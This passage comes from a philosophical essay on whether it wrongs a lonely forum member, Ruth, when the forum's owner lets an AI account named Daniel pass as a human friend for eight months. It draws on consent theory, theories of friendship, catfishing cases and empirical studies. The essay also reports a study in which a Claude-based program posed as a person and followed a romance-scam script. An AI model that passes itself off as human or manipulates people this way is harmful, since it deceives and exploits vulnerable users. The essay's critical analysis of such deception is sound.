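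The premise that deception removes consent is the controversial one, and Dougherty has three arguments for it. One is that each person decides which features of a sexual encounter matter to her. Victoria wants to sleep only with someone who shares her love of peace and animals. Chloe, a soldier who cares about animals mainly as food, pretends to be a humanitarian who loves them. To say that Victoria consented anyway, we would have to treat Chloe's job and opinions as peripheral to the encounter, and Dougherty thinks only Victoria can decide that.

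In another argument, Aisha asks to bring her chihuahua to Dougherty's flat and, knowing that Dougherty loathes chihuahuas, says it is a Great Dane. Dougherty agreed to admit a dog but not that dog, so Aisha has in effect trespassed. The same is true if she isn't sure how Dougherty feels about chihuahuas and lies just in case.

The last argument rests on what Dougherty calls the Intentions Thesis, that we waive only the rights we intend to waive. Intentions have unstated limits. A woman looking for a puppy doesn't intend to buy a rabid one, even if she has never thought about rabies. So when we consent, we allow a restricted range of possibilities, and a hidden deal-breaker puts what actually happens outside that range. On this account, Ruth consented to write to Daniel only if he was human, even though she never told him so.

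Frank and Klincewicz (2022), in *The Moral Rights and Wrongs of Online Dating and HookUps*, extend the argument to catfishing. In their summary of Dougherty, a person who would not have had sex "(or a relationship)" without the deception has not consented to it. They added the words in brackets without giving a separate argument for them. They also say that the wrong comes in degrees, from a flattering old photograph up to a false age, race or gender on which someone builds a relationship. Deception about being human presumably belongs at the serious end. But Dougherty's conclusion is so severe because sex involves a right over one's own body. To extend it to Ruth, we have to say which of her rights the owner needed her permission to cross.

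### What needed Ruth's consent

Talking with Ruth about clematis probably didn't require her consent. Anyone may answer a post on a public forum, so she has no right against being answered that her consent could waive. Liberto (2017), in *Intention and sexual consent*, makes a related point about sex, that our intentions may not match the rights we hold. Ruth may intend to chat only with human beings, but that doesn't mean she has a right that everyone who chats with her be human.

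She does have a right to decide how to spend her evenings. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, argue that deceiving people about a decision that is theirs to make is a pro tanto wrong, whether or not it invalidates any consent, because it interferes with the decision. For the gardening talk, this seems to describe the wrong better than missing consent does. It is also close to what Hill said about autonomy, so the consent view adds little here to the view based on respect.

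Secrets are different, because people have some say over who knows them. Suppose Ruth tells Daniel why her marriage ended, and the owner can read what she wrote. *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex* (Manson, 2017) describes a man who impersonates a woman's canoeing partner and asks if he may take her canoe. She says "of course," but he doesn't have permission, because she meant her answer for someone else. The owner is in a similar position, because Ruth also meant her account for someone else.

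The owner could reply with another of Manson's examples. A woman often sees a shabby man called Bob wandering the streets at night, and she leaves out a parcel of winter clothes with his name on it. Bob is a well-paid professor of logic who doesn't notice what he wears. Manson thinks that Bob may take the clothes, because she gave permission to him and was merely wrong about his circumstances. Perhaps Ruth likewise confided in Daniel, whatever Daniel turned out to be. Her permission might then extend to the program, although Bob didn't try to look homeless, whereas somebody gave the program a man's name. It doesn't extend to the owner, whom Ruth never addressed, though she has less to complain about if nobody ever opens the records.

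Nothing sexual happens between Ruth and Daniel, but suppose their messages had become sexual in the sixth month. Dougherty's argument would then apply almost unchanged, even without physical contact. Frank and Klincewicz argue that sending someone an unwanted explicit picture is wrong because it involves them in a sexual activity without their consent, so consent matters online too. Ruth would have agreed to an exchange with a man who desired her, and any photograph she sent would have been meant for him to see.

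Romance without sex is a harder case for this view, because falling in love with someone doesn't obviously waive a right. The nearest real cases come from British undercover policing, though those relationships were also sexual. Rothwell reports in the Law Gazette that in 2015 the Metropolitan Police apologised and paid substantial compensation to seven women whom undercover officers had deceived into long-term relationships. Police Spies Out of Lives, the women's campaign group, maintains that the relationships were not consensual. By its account, prosecutors decided that the officers had no case to answer because of their "genuine feelings", and in 2018 the courts upheld that decision in the case of a woman known as Monica. A former officer later admitted he knew that another woman would have refused him if she had known who he was. The forum's owner could not easily defend himself by citing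 genuine feelings, because he has none for Ruth and it is doubtful that the program does.

The owner also keeps what Ruth wrote. When she joined, she probably clicked a button that let the forum store her messages, but Frank and Klincewicz point out that such agreements tell users very little about what they are accepting. Even if Ruth read every line, she would have thought she was letting a forum store letters between two of its members. But the owner ran the program that prompted her to write the letters, and then kept them.

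People can usually withdraw their consent. In Dougherty's example, a customer can tell her hairdresser to stop at any moment. Ruth can't make sensible use of this power in version A because she doesn't know who has her letters. So the problem continues as long as the records exist, even if she and Daniel stop writing. In version B she can ask the owner to delete them, and an owner who refused would be keeping them against her stated wishes.

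### Objections to the deal-breaker test

On Dougherty's account, trivial lies can invalidate consent. *Not What I Agreed To* (Tilton and Ichikawa 2021) gives the example of Caroline, who tells her date Shondra that she enjoyed the art at Shondra's daughter's show, when in fact she thought it was stupid. If Shondra would have gone home alone had she known this, his account implies that she didn't consent to sex with Caroline that night, which most people find absurd.

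Manson answers that deal-breakers vary in strength. A woman who avoids older men might have made an exception for the witty one who dyed his hair, but a devout woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion would not have made one for anybody. Manson suggests that only strong deal-breakers invalidate consent, and he measures their strength by how different things would have to be for the person to say yes. Bromwich and Millum think the strength of a deal-breaker is irrelevant. If the deceiver told the woman the next morning that she wouldn't have minded had her life gone slightly differently, she could reply that he deceived her in the life she has.

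For friendship, an easier answer is to accept that consent failed but deny that the failure was grave. On Dougherty's own account, the gravity depends on which right was violated, not on the lie. Someone who lies to get into your garden is trespassing, but the wrong is minor. So an owner who got half an hour of Ruth's conversation by deception did her a small wrong at most. Getting eight months of confidences that way is more serious, and getting sexual messages would be more serious still.

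People can also have silly or ugly deal-breakers. Dougherty accepts that a racist who sleeps only with people of his own race has consented only to sex with them, because we have to respect people's wills as they are. But someone who wants only partners born under Pisces may be responsible for saying so. Tilton and Ichikawa don't think this goes far enough. In one of their cases, Greg sleeps with Laura without knowing that she is trans, which would have put him off. They think she need not have violated his consent.

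On their account, convention settles what a "yes" means when the speaker leaves something unsaid, and people with unusual conditions have to state them. Ruth didn't need to state her condition, since members assume an unmarked account belongs to a person. That could change if AI members became common enough for newcomers to expect them. Dougherty disagrees, because a fraud doesn't become consensual by becoming common. The disagreement doesn't affect version C, where Ruth did ask.

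Tilton and Ichikawa also disagree with Dougherty about someone who wouldn't have minded. They describe a man who secretly removes a condom during sex. The woman finds out afterwards, isn't bothered, and would have agreed had he asked. He hid no deal-breaker, so her consent is valid by Dougherty's test. Tilton and Ichikawa say that he violated her consent, because she had agreed to sex with a condom. By the same reasoning, even if Ruth wouldn't have minded the truth, she had agreed only to confide in a man.

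It may also be unclear what Ruth would have refused. Tilton and Ichikawa show that the answer can depend on how much of the truth a person hears. In their example, Janet would never sleep with a registered Republican. Ted is registered only so that he can vote for the most liberal candidate in the Republican primary, and Janet would be happy with that if she knew why he had done it. Similarly, Ruth might have logged off if the owner had told her only that Daniel was an AI, but stayed if she had also known how much better she would feel by the spring. The deal-breaker test doesn't settle which answer counts.

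This view also fails to separate deception from bad luck. Dougherty describes a case in which Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused them if she had known. Dougherty concludes that Courtney didn't consent, although Candace has a full excuse. Bromwich and Millum think this sets too strict a standard for consent. Almost everyone has some trait that would put off a new partner, so two near-strangers would have to spend an hour questioning each other before having sex. People who merely regretted a decision could also count as never having consented to it.

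Bromwich and Millum therefore look at what the deceiver did. On their account, consent fails when someone hides a fact they have reason to think would be decisive, and so controls the other person's choice, much as a threat would. Candace did not control Courtney's choice, because she knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, but the owner knew that Daniel was an AI. If the owner kept quiet because some members would leave if they found out, and Ruth is one of them, then her agreement to share her secrets was not voluntary. If she would have stayed, the owner still interfered with her decision, but her consent is valid.

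Dougherty has since moved in a similar direction. Woodard writes in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* that Dougherty's later book drops the claim that our intentions determine what we consent to. If you tell a friend "bring your dog" while picturing a golden retriever, and your friend has a Labrador, your friend is still allowed to bring it. The scope of your consent depends on how the evidence supports reading your words, including evidence that the other person has a duty to collect. Woodard objects that this makes real disputes very hard to settle. Ruth's case is easier than most, because the owner has eight months of letters written to a man and could have asked her at any time.

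Consent may be the wrong model for friendship. Friends don't begin by giving each other permission, and most friendships survive the discovery of facts that would have kept them from starting. Suppose you would never have spoken to a colleague had you known how he voted, and you find out after ten years of lunches. It would be odd to say that you never consented to the lunches. A defender of the consent view can concede this and still apply the argument to secrets, sexual messages and records, where permission plainly matters. This narrower argument leaves out much of what Ruth might mind, but it is the strongest part of the consent view.

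### An experiment on choosing

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing an AI changes what people get from it, in three studies with 1,951 participants. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63 and 76 percent chose the AI, depending on the study. In two of the studies, the researchers then ignored the choice and assigned partners at random, so only some people got the kind they had chosen. Participants texted with their partner for five minutes, knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

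The analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience, 529 of them with an AI. People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wanting to continue than people who talked to a human did. People who chose a human but got the AI gave higher ratings than people who talked to a human only on satisfaction. Among those who talked to a human, having chosen one made no significant difference. A language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the person had chosen an AI, so the difference seems to come from how people perceived the replies.

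This doesn't show that choosing is valuable in itself. The researchers randomised the partners but not the choices, and people who chose the AI already thought it much less judgmental than a human, so they may simply have liked it more. To isolate the effect of choosing, a study would need to compare people with the same preference, only some of whom got to act on it.

The experiment also included no one like Ruth, who wanted a person and got an AI she believed was one. She may have enjoyed Daniel as much as she would have enjoyed a person. A defender of the consent view can accept that, since a patient can be delighted with an operation she never agreed to. The ratings are a bigger problem for the owner, because people who wanted a human and knowingly got an AI liked it about as well as others liked a human stranger. So even members who would have preferred a person might have accepted Daniel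 if they had been told he was an AI.

Talking to the AI also shifted people's preferences toward AI. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, against 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human. The shift appeared even among people who had first asked for a human. Shi and colleagues found a smaller change in the four-week ChatGPT trial that Smith and colleagues also describe. The share who said they would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, and the share who said they would do so with a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. Almost all of the change came from participants asked to talk about personal matters or whatever they liked. Both studies measured stated preferences, not whom people later turned to.

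### Approval afterwards and agreement beforehand

Suppose in version B Ruth says she is glad nobody told her and would do it all again. The owner might take this as late consent. Bromwich and Millum think it can't be, because a decision that somebody controlled doesn't become less controlled when the person changes her mind about it. They object that Dougherty's original test seems to let later approval make invalid consent valid.

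Ruth's approval is also poor evidence of what she would have said on the first night. If five minutes with an AI can change people's preferences, eight months with Daniel probably changed hers. The owner would then be relying on approval that the deception helped to produce. Her approval still matters. She can forgive the owner, let the forum keep her letters and go on writing to Daniel, now knowing that he is an AI.

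Agreement beforehand is more promising, and researchers already use it. Bromwich and Millum note that in medical research, concealment is taken very seriously because it may hide a deal-breaker, but psychologists often can't tell participants what a study is about without spoiling it. US federal rules exempt some low-risk behavioural studies that involve deception from full ethical review if participants agree in advance to be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purposes. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if no honest method would work, forbids deception about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress, and requires researchers to explain the deception by the time they finish collecting data.

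So people can agree to be deceived without knowing what the deception will be, as poker players do. Someone who accepted unidentified AI members when she joined the forum would have little complaint about chatting with one about clematis. It is less clear that her agreement would cover an AI confidant, because she was probably thinking of a few bots in the threads, not eight months of private letters. Dougherty would call this an unspoken limit on her consent, like the one about rabid puppies.

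A participant in a study also knows that the study will end and that somebody will then explain it. Ruth would need something similar, such as a date on which the forum would identify its AI members. Frank and Klincewicz suggest that dating apps could check in with users regularly instead of relying on one click at the start. A forum could ask all its members every month whether they are still happy with the arrangement.

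Such an agreement could even cover the lie in version C, since players in a bluffing game have agreed to hear lies. But Ruth would then know that any AI on the forum might say "yes, I'm human", and she would have much less reason to believe it.

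## The view that a friend was missing

Even if Ruth had agreed beforehand to unidentified AI members, she could still say, after learning about Daniel, that for eight months she thought she had a friend and she didn't. This complaint depends on the claim that someone who doesn't care about you for your own sake is not your friend, however good their company.

### What friendship requires

The classic account is in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle says that a friend wishes you well for your own sake. He thinks it would be ridiculous to wish wine well, because you only want it to keep so that you can have it yourself. Goodwill must also be mutual to count as friendship, and even then two people are not friends if neither knows how the other feels.

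Aristotle accepts that people call each other friends because they find each other useful or pleasant. These friendships end easily, because each person loves the benefit rather than the other person. The best kind of friendship rests on character, is rare, and takes time. He quotes the proverb that people can't know each other until they have eaten salt together.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, keep most of this account but rely less on virtue. On their view, friends treat each other's good as an end in itself, recognise and welcome each other's care, and share some part of their lives. Ruth and Daniel talked a good deal, and she probably did care about him. But if the program can't care, nobody returned her concern, and she was mistaken in believing that Daniel cared about her. Annie, in Richards's Fake Friend case, also lacks a friend's care, although Betty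 could at least come to like her.

Lott and Hasselberger describe a heartless vet who looks after animals very well but only for the fee, and who would as readily harm them if that paid better. If you learned that a good friend had always seen you this way, you would stop thinking of her as a friend, even though her warm words and presents would be the same as before. In Ruth's case, the owner resembles the vet more than Daniel does. Daniel is a program with no obvious motive of its own, but the owner would have had no reason to let Daniel keep writing to Ruth if her visits had stopped being useful to the forum.

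### Counterfeit friends

Greek writers compared false friends to false money before Aristotle did. *A Brother or a Counterfeit* (Sententiae Antiquae, 2019) translates lines in which the poet Theognis tells a young man that a wise person easily detects bad silver and gold, and that people can survive the losses. He considers a dear friend with a deceptive heart a far more painful counterfeit.

Aristotle uses the comparison to decide who is to blame. If a man thinks someone loves him for his character, and the other person has done nothing to suggest it, he must blame himself. If the other person pretended, the man has a just complaint, and a stronger one than victims of forgery have, because friendship is worth more than money. Daniel's name and his messages asking how Ruth was settling in suggested to her that he was a man, even though he never claims to be one in version A. This counts against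 the owner's possible defence that she deceived herself.

Alexis Elder's *False friends and false coinage* (2016) applies Aristotle's remark to companion robots. In a blog post that year, Elder discusses Paro, a robotic seal that comforts nursing home residents. She accepts that residents feel less lonely and show fewer physical signs of stress after spending time with such robots. But she worries that some residents, especially those who are already confused, will think they have made a friend.

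To show why that matters when nobody feels any worse, Elder asks you to imagine choosing between two lives and then forgetting that you chose. In the first, named after the film *The Truman Show*, your friends are actors who never exploit you or betray your confidence, but who don't care about you or enjoy your company. In the second, your friends are what they seem to be. Elder guesses that most people would choose the second life, although both would feel the same.

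A reader of the post objected that this choice is too easy because nobody has to give up any happiness to get the real friends, which is also Weijers's point in his freebie problem. Elder replied that the choice is only one of several judgements that need explaining. We also care about our friends' motives. In a well-known example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, a friend who visits you in hospital turns out to have come purely out of duty. Elder thinks the simplest explanation for all these judgements is that we want the people we care about to care about us. This argument is stronger than the comparison of the two lives alone, but a hedonist can still say that we care about motives because they help us predict what a friend will do when helping us becomes a nuisance.

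Elder also compares the wrong to giving confused patients Monopoly money and letting them think it is their wages. Monopoly money is not bad in itself, but this would be bad even if the patients never tried to spend it. One weakness of the comparison is that money is useful only because people accept it, so a forged banknote that nobody ever refuses does its holder no harm. If friendship were valuable in the same way, Ruth would have lost nothing in version A, so Elder must also claim that we value friendship for itself.

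Still, relying on a friend resembles spending money. Suppose Ruth breaks her wrist in November and needs someone to fetch her from the hospital. Daniel would have to make an excuse. In version A as described, she never asks, so she never finds out, but all winter she has thought there was someone she could ask.

Elder concedes that deceiving lonely people may sometimes be the best of the bad options, because in some care homes the real choice may be between isolation with loneliness and isolation without it. She argues that the deception is still morally bad in some respect, and that carers should try to make it less so. She recommends robots that are unlikely to fool anyone. A robot seal is a good choice because people rarely meet seals, while a realistic robot baby might confuse some residents. By this standard Daniel is about as bad a design as possible, because a newcomer to a gardening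 forum expects to meet friendly men who like plants.

### Ruth's care for Daniel

Elder is mainly concerned with the care a lonely person doesn't receive. Lott and Hasselberger argue that it also makes no sense for a person to be a friend to a chatbot, because you can care about something for its own sake only if it has a good of its own. They compare a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car and cyanide is bad for a camel, but what counts as good condition for a car depends on what people want cars for. A camel's heart and lungs keep the camel going whether or not anyone wants to ride it. They think current chatbots are like the car.

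People who love a chatbot usually love the character it plays, and a character seems unlike a car. Lott and Hasselberger consider this objection and imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays someone in despair so that therapists can practise on it. A virus that made Lamentbot cheerful would break the software but might be good for the character, so the good of the two can differ. But they think the character is a tool too, because its makers chose its traits to serve a human purpose. In 2023 the company behind Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature. Some users said it was like losing a best friend, but few seem to have worried that their Replika was suffering.

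The argument covers only people who understand what the chatbot is. Lott and Hasselberger accept that someone who mistakenly thinks it has a life of its own can sensibly care about it, and Ruth made that mistake. When Daniel answered late, she may have hoped he wasn't ill. She may have sent him a photograph of the clematis on a wet evening to cheer him up. These were real kindnesses, but they probably did nobody any good. Lott and Hasselberger say that people flourish by loving others as well as by being loved, and in this respect Ruth is worse off than Annie, whose kindness at least reaches Betty.

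A hedonist would reply that Ruth still had the pleasure of being kind. But Ruth, like Mary with her novel, wanted more than a comforting belief.

### Whether a text-only friend is possible

The owner could also say that Ruth would not have had a close friend even if Daniel had been a man. Cocking and Matthews (2000) argue in *Unreal Friends* that it is psychologically impossible to form a close friendship from scratch through text alone. If they are right, Ruth lost less through the deception than she would think.

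Cocking and Matthews describe three accounts of what is special about close friends. On the mirror view, which they trace to Aristotle, we see our own character in our friends. On the secrets view, we trust them with private things. On the drawing view, friends shape each other. If Roger invites you to an art exhibition you wouldn't have thought of visiting, you go because he asked, and over the years you may become a little more like him. They argue that on all three accounts friends must interpret each other, which includes noticing traits the other person didn't mean to show. Online, people choose what to show and so present a skewed picture of themselves.

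The conclusion seems too strong. In a later book, Elder argues that text messages and social media can help people develop and enrich friendships. Lott and Hasselberger require only some degree of shared life, which months of letters could provide. Cocking and Matthews also admit that online relationships are an important good for some people, so even on their view the relationship Ruth thought she had would have been worth having.

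Their point about control counts more against Daniel than against a human correspondent. A man who writes most evenings for eight months will sometimes be curt, or forget something that matters to Ruth, and she will learn about him from it. Daniel's slips can teach her only about the software, or about what its operator thought would look human. The influence also runs mostly one way. If Daniel recommends hellebores, Ruth may plant them and come to love them. She can influence what he writes to her, but she is probably not changing anybody's tastes.

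### Catfishers, broadcasters and undercover officers

Long before chatbots could write convincing letters, people felt close to someone who was not the friend they seemed to be. The table compares the case of Daniel with three earlier kinds of relationship.

| Tie | Is a person there? | Do they know you? | Do they care about you? | Is their identity true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catfisher | Yes | Often well | Sometimes | No |
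| Broadcaster with devoted viewers | Yes | No | At most as part of an audience | Mostly |
| Undercover officer | Yes | Intimately | Perhaps | No |
| Daniel | Probably not | The program can use what Ruth wrote | Probably not | No |

In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described audiences' ties with broadcasters. The Philosophers' Magazine quotes their remark that radio, television and film "give the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer". One of their examples was the American radio programme *Lonesome Gal*, in which a woman talked to her listeners as if to one man at home with her. They reported that thousands of men wrote to propose marriage.

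The magazine sets out three views of such ties. They may have the same kind of value as love and friendship, because they connect people to something outside themselves. They may be harmful, because they use up energy that should go into real relationships. Or they may simply be entertainment. On any of these views the listener lacks a friend, but he can easily work out that other men are listening, and the presenter hasn't hidden it. If he forgets, he is more like Aristotle's man who deceived himself, although a script like that one made it somewhat easier.

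Catfishers do hide who they are, and Frank and Klincewicz sort them into four kinds by motive. Some want money, gifts or other favours. Some want to torment, monitor or take revenge on the other person. Their example is Alex, a British hairdresser whose online fiancé turned out to be a woman he had once called boring. Others fear that the person they like would reject them as they are, and others want to experience life as someone else. The forum's owner is closest to the first kind, if Ruth's visits to the forum count as a favour, and doesn't want to hurt her, win her love or experience life as Daniel.

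Frank and Klincewicz argue that catfishing wrongs people by spoiling a shared history. We love particular people and would not trade a friend for a richer or cleverer one. Shared history is part of the relationship, which is why it is so sad when one partner loses their memory. A catfisher casts doubt on whether the moments of joy and intimacy were authentic. When the truth comes out, the victim also has to retell the story as one of victimhood, and often comes to see their life differently.

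The retelling requires a discovery, so it can happen to Ruth in version B but not in version A. The doubt about authenticity is more useful here, since whether the moments were authentic doesn't depend on anyone asking. But Frank and Klincewicz also observe that both parties to a catfishing relationship often feel a real and meaningful connection while it lasts. A shy man who spends a year writing to someone under a false name will remember that year too, and he and the other person could try to work out which parts were true. Ruth is probably the only one who remembers her evenings with Daniel, although the forum has a record of them.

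The best-known British case was unpleasant. Scott describes how Kirat Assi, a Londoner, fell in love online with Bobby, supposedly a cardiologist in New York. Her younger cousin Simran had invented Bobby, and kept up the deception for almost a decade, running more than fifty fake profiles around him. After a supposed accident in 2014, Bobby relied on Assi as his lifeline and began to strictly control her life. Simran confessed in 2018. Assi later told Netflix Tudum's *Today, Kirat Assi Says 'Sweet Bobby' Is Just One Chapter* that when she had no support, she could speak only in groups for people who had experienced coercive control.

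The police found no criminal offence that fitted. Assi sued instead, and the case settled with a payment and a private apology, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2025). Scott lists the grounds of her claim as misuse of private information, harassment and infringement of her data rights. None of them concerns the loss of Bobby. In 1970 England abolished "heartbalm" actions, which had compensated people for broken hearts. A woman in Ruth's position could probably complain about her letters under privacy or data protection law, but not about the friend.

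Assi's case also shows that having a real person on the other side can make things worse. Her deceiver knew her family and habits, and had years to see what the deception was doing to her. Eastern Eye reports that the betrayal left Assi devastated partly because it came from someone she considered family. Ruth has no such betrayer, unless she feels that way about the forum's owner.

British undercover officers joined protest groups under false names and had relationships with people who took them for fellow activists. The environmental campaigner Helen Steel lived with one of them, who called himself John Barker. He disappeared in 1992 after seeming to have a breakdown. While searching for him, she discovered that the real John Barker had died of leukaemia as a child and that her partner had taken the boy's name. In its 2015 apology, the Metropolitan Police described the relationships as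 an abuse of police power that had caused significant trauma.

Parts of these relationships were presumably happy, since the women stayed or went looking for the men. The officers were physically present and knew their partners intimately, and some may have loved them. They did better than Daniel on three of the table's four questions but did much greater wrong. The broadcaster's admirer has hardly any of what makes a friendship, and usually nobody has wronged him. So we can't judge how badly someone has acted by how much of a friendship is missing.

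### The case for AI friends

Danaher thinks critics exaggerate what AI companions lack. In a 2017 essay for IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technology, he lists four conditions that philosophers often set for the best kind of friendship: friends share values and interests, present themselves honestly, meet as equals, and spend time together in varied circumstances. Critics say robots fail all four because they have no inner life to share, their makers give them features that suggest one, they are too different from us to be our equals, and most can interact with us only in limited ways.

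Danaher says that robots may one day meet the conditions. He also applies to robots his argument that we can judge other people's feelings only by what they do, so a robot that performs as well as a human friend is as much a friend. He admits that people will be hard to persuade, but in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) he concludes that it is reasonable to consider robots friends, even in the sense Aristotle considered best.

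We judge our friends by what they do in order to find out how they feel about us, just as a doctor reads a temperature chart to find out about an infection. The actors in Elder's thought experiment perform perfectly, and most of us still think something is missing. Danaher could answer that actors behave differently when they leave the stage, so better evidence would expose them. But there is similar evidence about a program. The owner can read Daniel's instructions, and may find that on the same evening he told three other members how much he had looked forward to hearing from them.

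Danaher also argues, without relying on performance, that robots can be pleasant or useful friends even if they can't be ideal ones. He thinks such friendships can be entirely one-sided. Soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb disposal robot called Boomer a military funeral with a 21-gun salute, because it had saved their lives many times and seemed to have a personality. Danaher says his tennis partner could lie about his job, family and education without really affecting the pleasure of their matches.

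By this standard Daniel was a good friend to Ruth, since she enjoyed his company as people enjoy tennis. But Danaher also says that it is much worse to discover a lie if you thought you had the best kind of friendship. He defends lesser friendships with robots, provided we can keep the different types separate in our minds. The soldiers could do this, but Ruth couldn't, because she thought Daniel was a man who liked her. Elder makes a similar point. She is open to the idea that today's robots could be useful friends, but Aristotle's complaint was about people who pass off one type of friendship as another.

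Danaher also discusses the worry that easy companionship will spoil people for demanding friendships, but he thinks robots could help instead. An elderly man who relies on his friend for daily care is not on an equal footing with her, and a robot that took over some of the care might let them be friends again. This is a good argument for robots that everyone involved recognises as robots. It does little to help the owner, because Daniel is not helping Ruth with any friendship she already has.

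Weber-Guskar (2021), in *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence*, argues against the objection from lack of mutuality, which holds that nobody can have a good emotional relationship with an AI system because such a relationship requires both sides to have feelings for each other, and AI systems have none. She rejects the requirement of mutual feelings. Parents have good relationships with babies, who don't feel the same way about them, and people have good relationships with severely disabled relatives who may be unable to return their feelings. People also have good relationships with pets, and though a dog may be fond of its owner, she says, a parakeet hardly is.

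These examples show that the two sides need not feel the same things. They are less convincing as evidence that one side need not feel anything, because babies and parakeets can be hungry or frightened. Babies and parakeets also have a good of their own, as Lott and Hasselberger require. Weber-Guskar anticipates the objection about feelings and replies that affection is a way of valuing an individual, which doesn't presuppose that the individual has feelings. We only have to be careful what our emotions are about. It is a mistake to be happy because an AI is happy, but not to be happy because it smiles or pays you a compliment.

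Ruth can't follow this advice. If she is pleased that Daniel is pleased about the clematis, she is pleased about something that probably never happened. Weber-Guskar's examples are three healthy adults who know what they have bought and have other people in their lives. One of them, Lydia, lives alone in New York during the pandemic and talks to Replika as well as phoning friends and family. Because she knows Replika is an AI, she can enjoy the conversation for what it is.

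Weber-Guskar also grants that one-sided relationships lack some of what adults value in each other. We like someone to understand us because they have felt something similar, and to recognise us as one vulnerable person recognises another. We also value a friend who is free to leave and stays. Ruth thought she had all of this. Daniel could offer only entertainment, steady attention and a chance to think aloud about her day, but that is worth something to a woman alone in a new town.

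Other philosophers loosen the definition of friendship. Ryland argues in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* that friendship comes in degrees and that people can have some degree of it with social robots now. Lott and Hasselberger object that she requires mutual goodwill but points only to the fact that social robots are built to interact with people and not to harm them. A machine can be built that way without wishing anybody well. *Valuable Asymmetrical Friendships* (2016) defends a valuable kind of friendship in which the friends can be significantly unequal. That account might cover Grandma and her grandson, but it is harder to apply when one of the two friends may not exist.

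Defenders and critics of AI friendship disagree much less about Ruth than about Lydia, since nearly all of their dispute concerns people who know they are talking to an AI. Kaczmarek, in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked*, thinks a man who lets his AI girlfriend's compliments move him may be deceiving himself a little but rarely deserves blame for it. But she calls a chatbot that a dating app user takes for a human "undeniably deceptive". In a doctoral thesis on robots, Hornsby separates people who really believe a robot is their friend, whom she considers delusional, from people who play at it. Ruth fits neither group, because she has an ordinary and reasonable belief about a man that happens to be false.

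### If Daniel has a mind

Daniel may have had experiences after all. Researchers disagree about whether any current AI system does, and there is no accepted test. If Daniel did, Lott and Hasselberger's comparison with cars would fail, because anything that can suffer has a good of its own, whatever its makers wanted it for. They already accept that people can breed dogs for companionship without making them mere tools. They might reply that a dog is alive and a program isn't, but it is hard to see why being alive should matter more than being able to suffer.

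Elder leaves room for artificial friends too. One reader asked her about Rachel, an android in the film *Blade Runner* who believes she is human. Elder answered that if Rachel has experiences, motives and a point of view, that might make her a person, and so a possible friend. The problem would then lie with anyone who refused to befriend her because of her origins.

Even if Daniel has a mind, he may not have been Ruth's friend. A mind that found her dull and wrote kindly because of its training would be like the colleague in Richards's Lunch case. It is also unclear whose mind it would be. One model can write messages for thousands of characters at once, as Claude did on the fake dating apps, and it may have no information about Ruth beyond what the forum's software gives it each evening.

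If something there did care about Ruth despite all this, her case would resemble the case of the shy catfisher. She would have had a friend and been wrong about who he was. That would be much better than having no friend, though she might then worry whether he had wanted to spend his evenings with her, since he had no way to leave. The owner can't use this possibility as a defence, because the owner has no better idea than anyone else whether it is true, and didn't set Daniel up to find Ruth a friend.

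### When a missing friend is a wrong

Being without a friend is usually a misfortune rather than a wrong. Ruth had no friends in the town when she arrived, but no particular person had wronged her. Weber-Guskar says there is no right to love, so someone who grows fond of a robot instead of the neighbour's child may be making a sad choice but is not neglecting a duty. Brownlee's right to decent social contact might give Ruth a claim on her society, but it would hardly oblige a gardening forum to supply her with a friend.

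Suppose a member of the forum writes a small program to answer questions about pruning, gives it his own first name as a joke, and then forgets about it. Ruth takes it for a man and becomes fond of it. The member was careless, but nobody intended this or knows about it, so she has been unlucky. In the third month the owner comes across her letters and leaves things as they are because she is visiting the site every day. The friend is missing just as before, but now someone knows about her mistake, could easily correct it and is benefiting from it. From then on she has a complaint against the owner. In the original case she has one from the first evening, because the owner set Daniel up to be taken for a man.

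The owner's conduct is wrong because it was deceptive, as the views based on respect and consent already imply, but the missing friend helps explain how serious the wrong is. If the owner had invented a human moderator called Susan, who only approved posts and deleted spam, members would have been wrong about her in the same way that Ruth was wrong about Daniel, but few would have minded much. Similarly, Aristotle thinks that faking a friendship gives more cause for complaint than forging a coin, though both are frauds, because of what the victim thought he had.

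The owner may also have made it harder for Ruth to find a real friend. Elder points out that a hot shower or a Tylenol can relieve the feeling of loneliness without making anyone less isolated. Someone who takes a painkiller for a bad tooth knows she still has to see the dentist, but nothing reminded Ruth that she was still isolated. She felt she was settling into the town, although the only person she had got to know there was Daniel.

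## How people react when they learn the truth

In version B, Ruth finds out after eight months that the only person she has got to know in the town is an AI. Epstein and Kirat Assi have described similar discoveries. Epstein felt like a fool, and Assi was devastated. But Epstein had been suspicious for weeks, and Assi's deceiver was a cousin who had taken control of her life, so we can't learn much from either case about how someone who was simply enjoying the company would react.

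Researchers have also hidden AI behind human names and asked people how they felt about it. Most answered while they still thought their partner was human, and others had believed from the start that it was an AI. Hardly anyone has asked people the same questions just after they found out, which is what version B is about.

### A week of messages

The week-long texting study by Gressel and colleagues came closest to Ruth's situation. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that each would message two partners on WhatsApp for at least fifteen minutes a day. One partner was a person, and the other was a program that ran mainly on Claude and called itself either Jairam, a freelance software engineer from Mumbai, or Ananya, a social media consultant from Delhi. The conversations were friendly and platonic.

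The researchers were studying romance scams, so both the program and the human partners followed a seven-day plan for their friendly conversations, based on scammers' playbooks. On the fourth day the program claimed to have a fever and a sore throat, to win sympathy. On the fifth it mentioned that it was helping a friend improve an app, and on the seventh it asked the volunteer to install the app, which was harmless, and review it.

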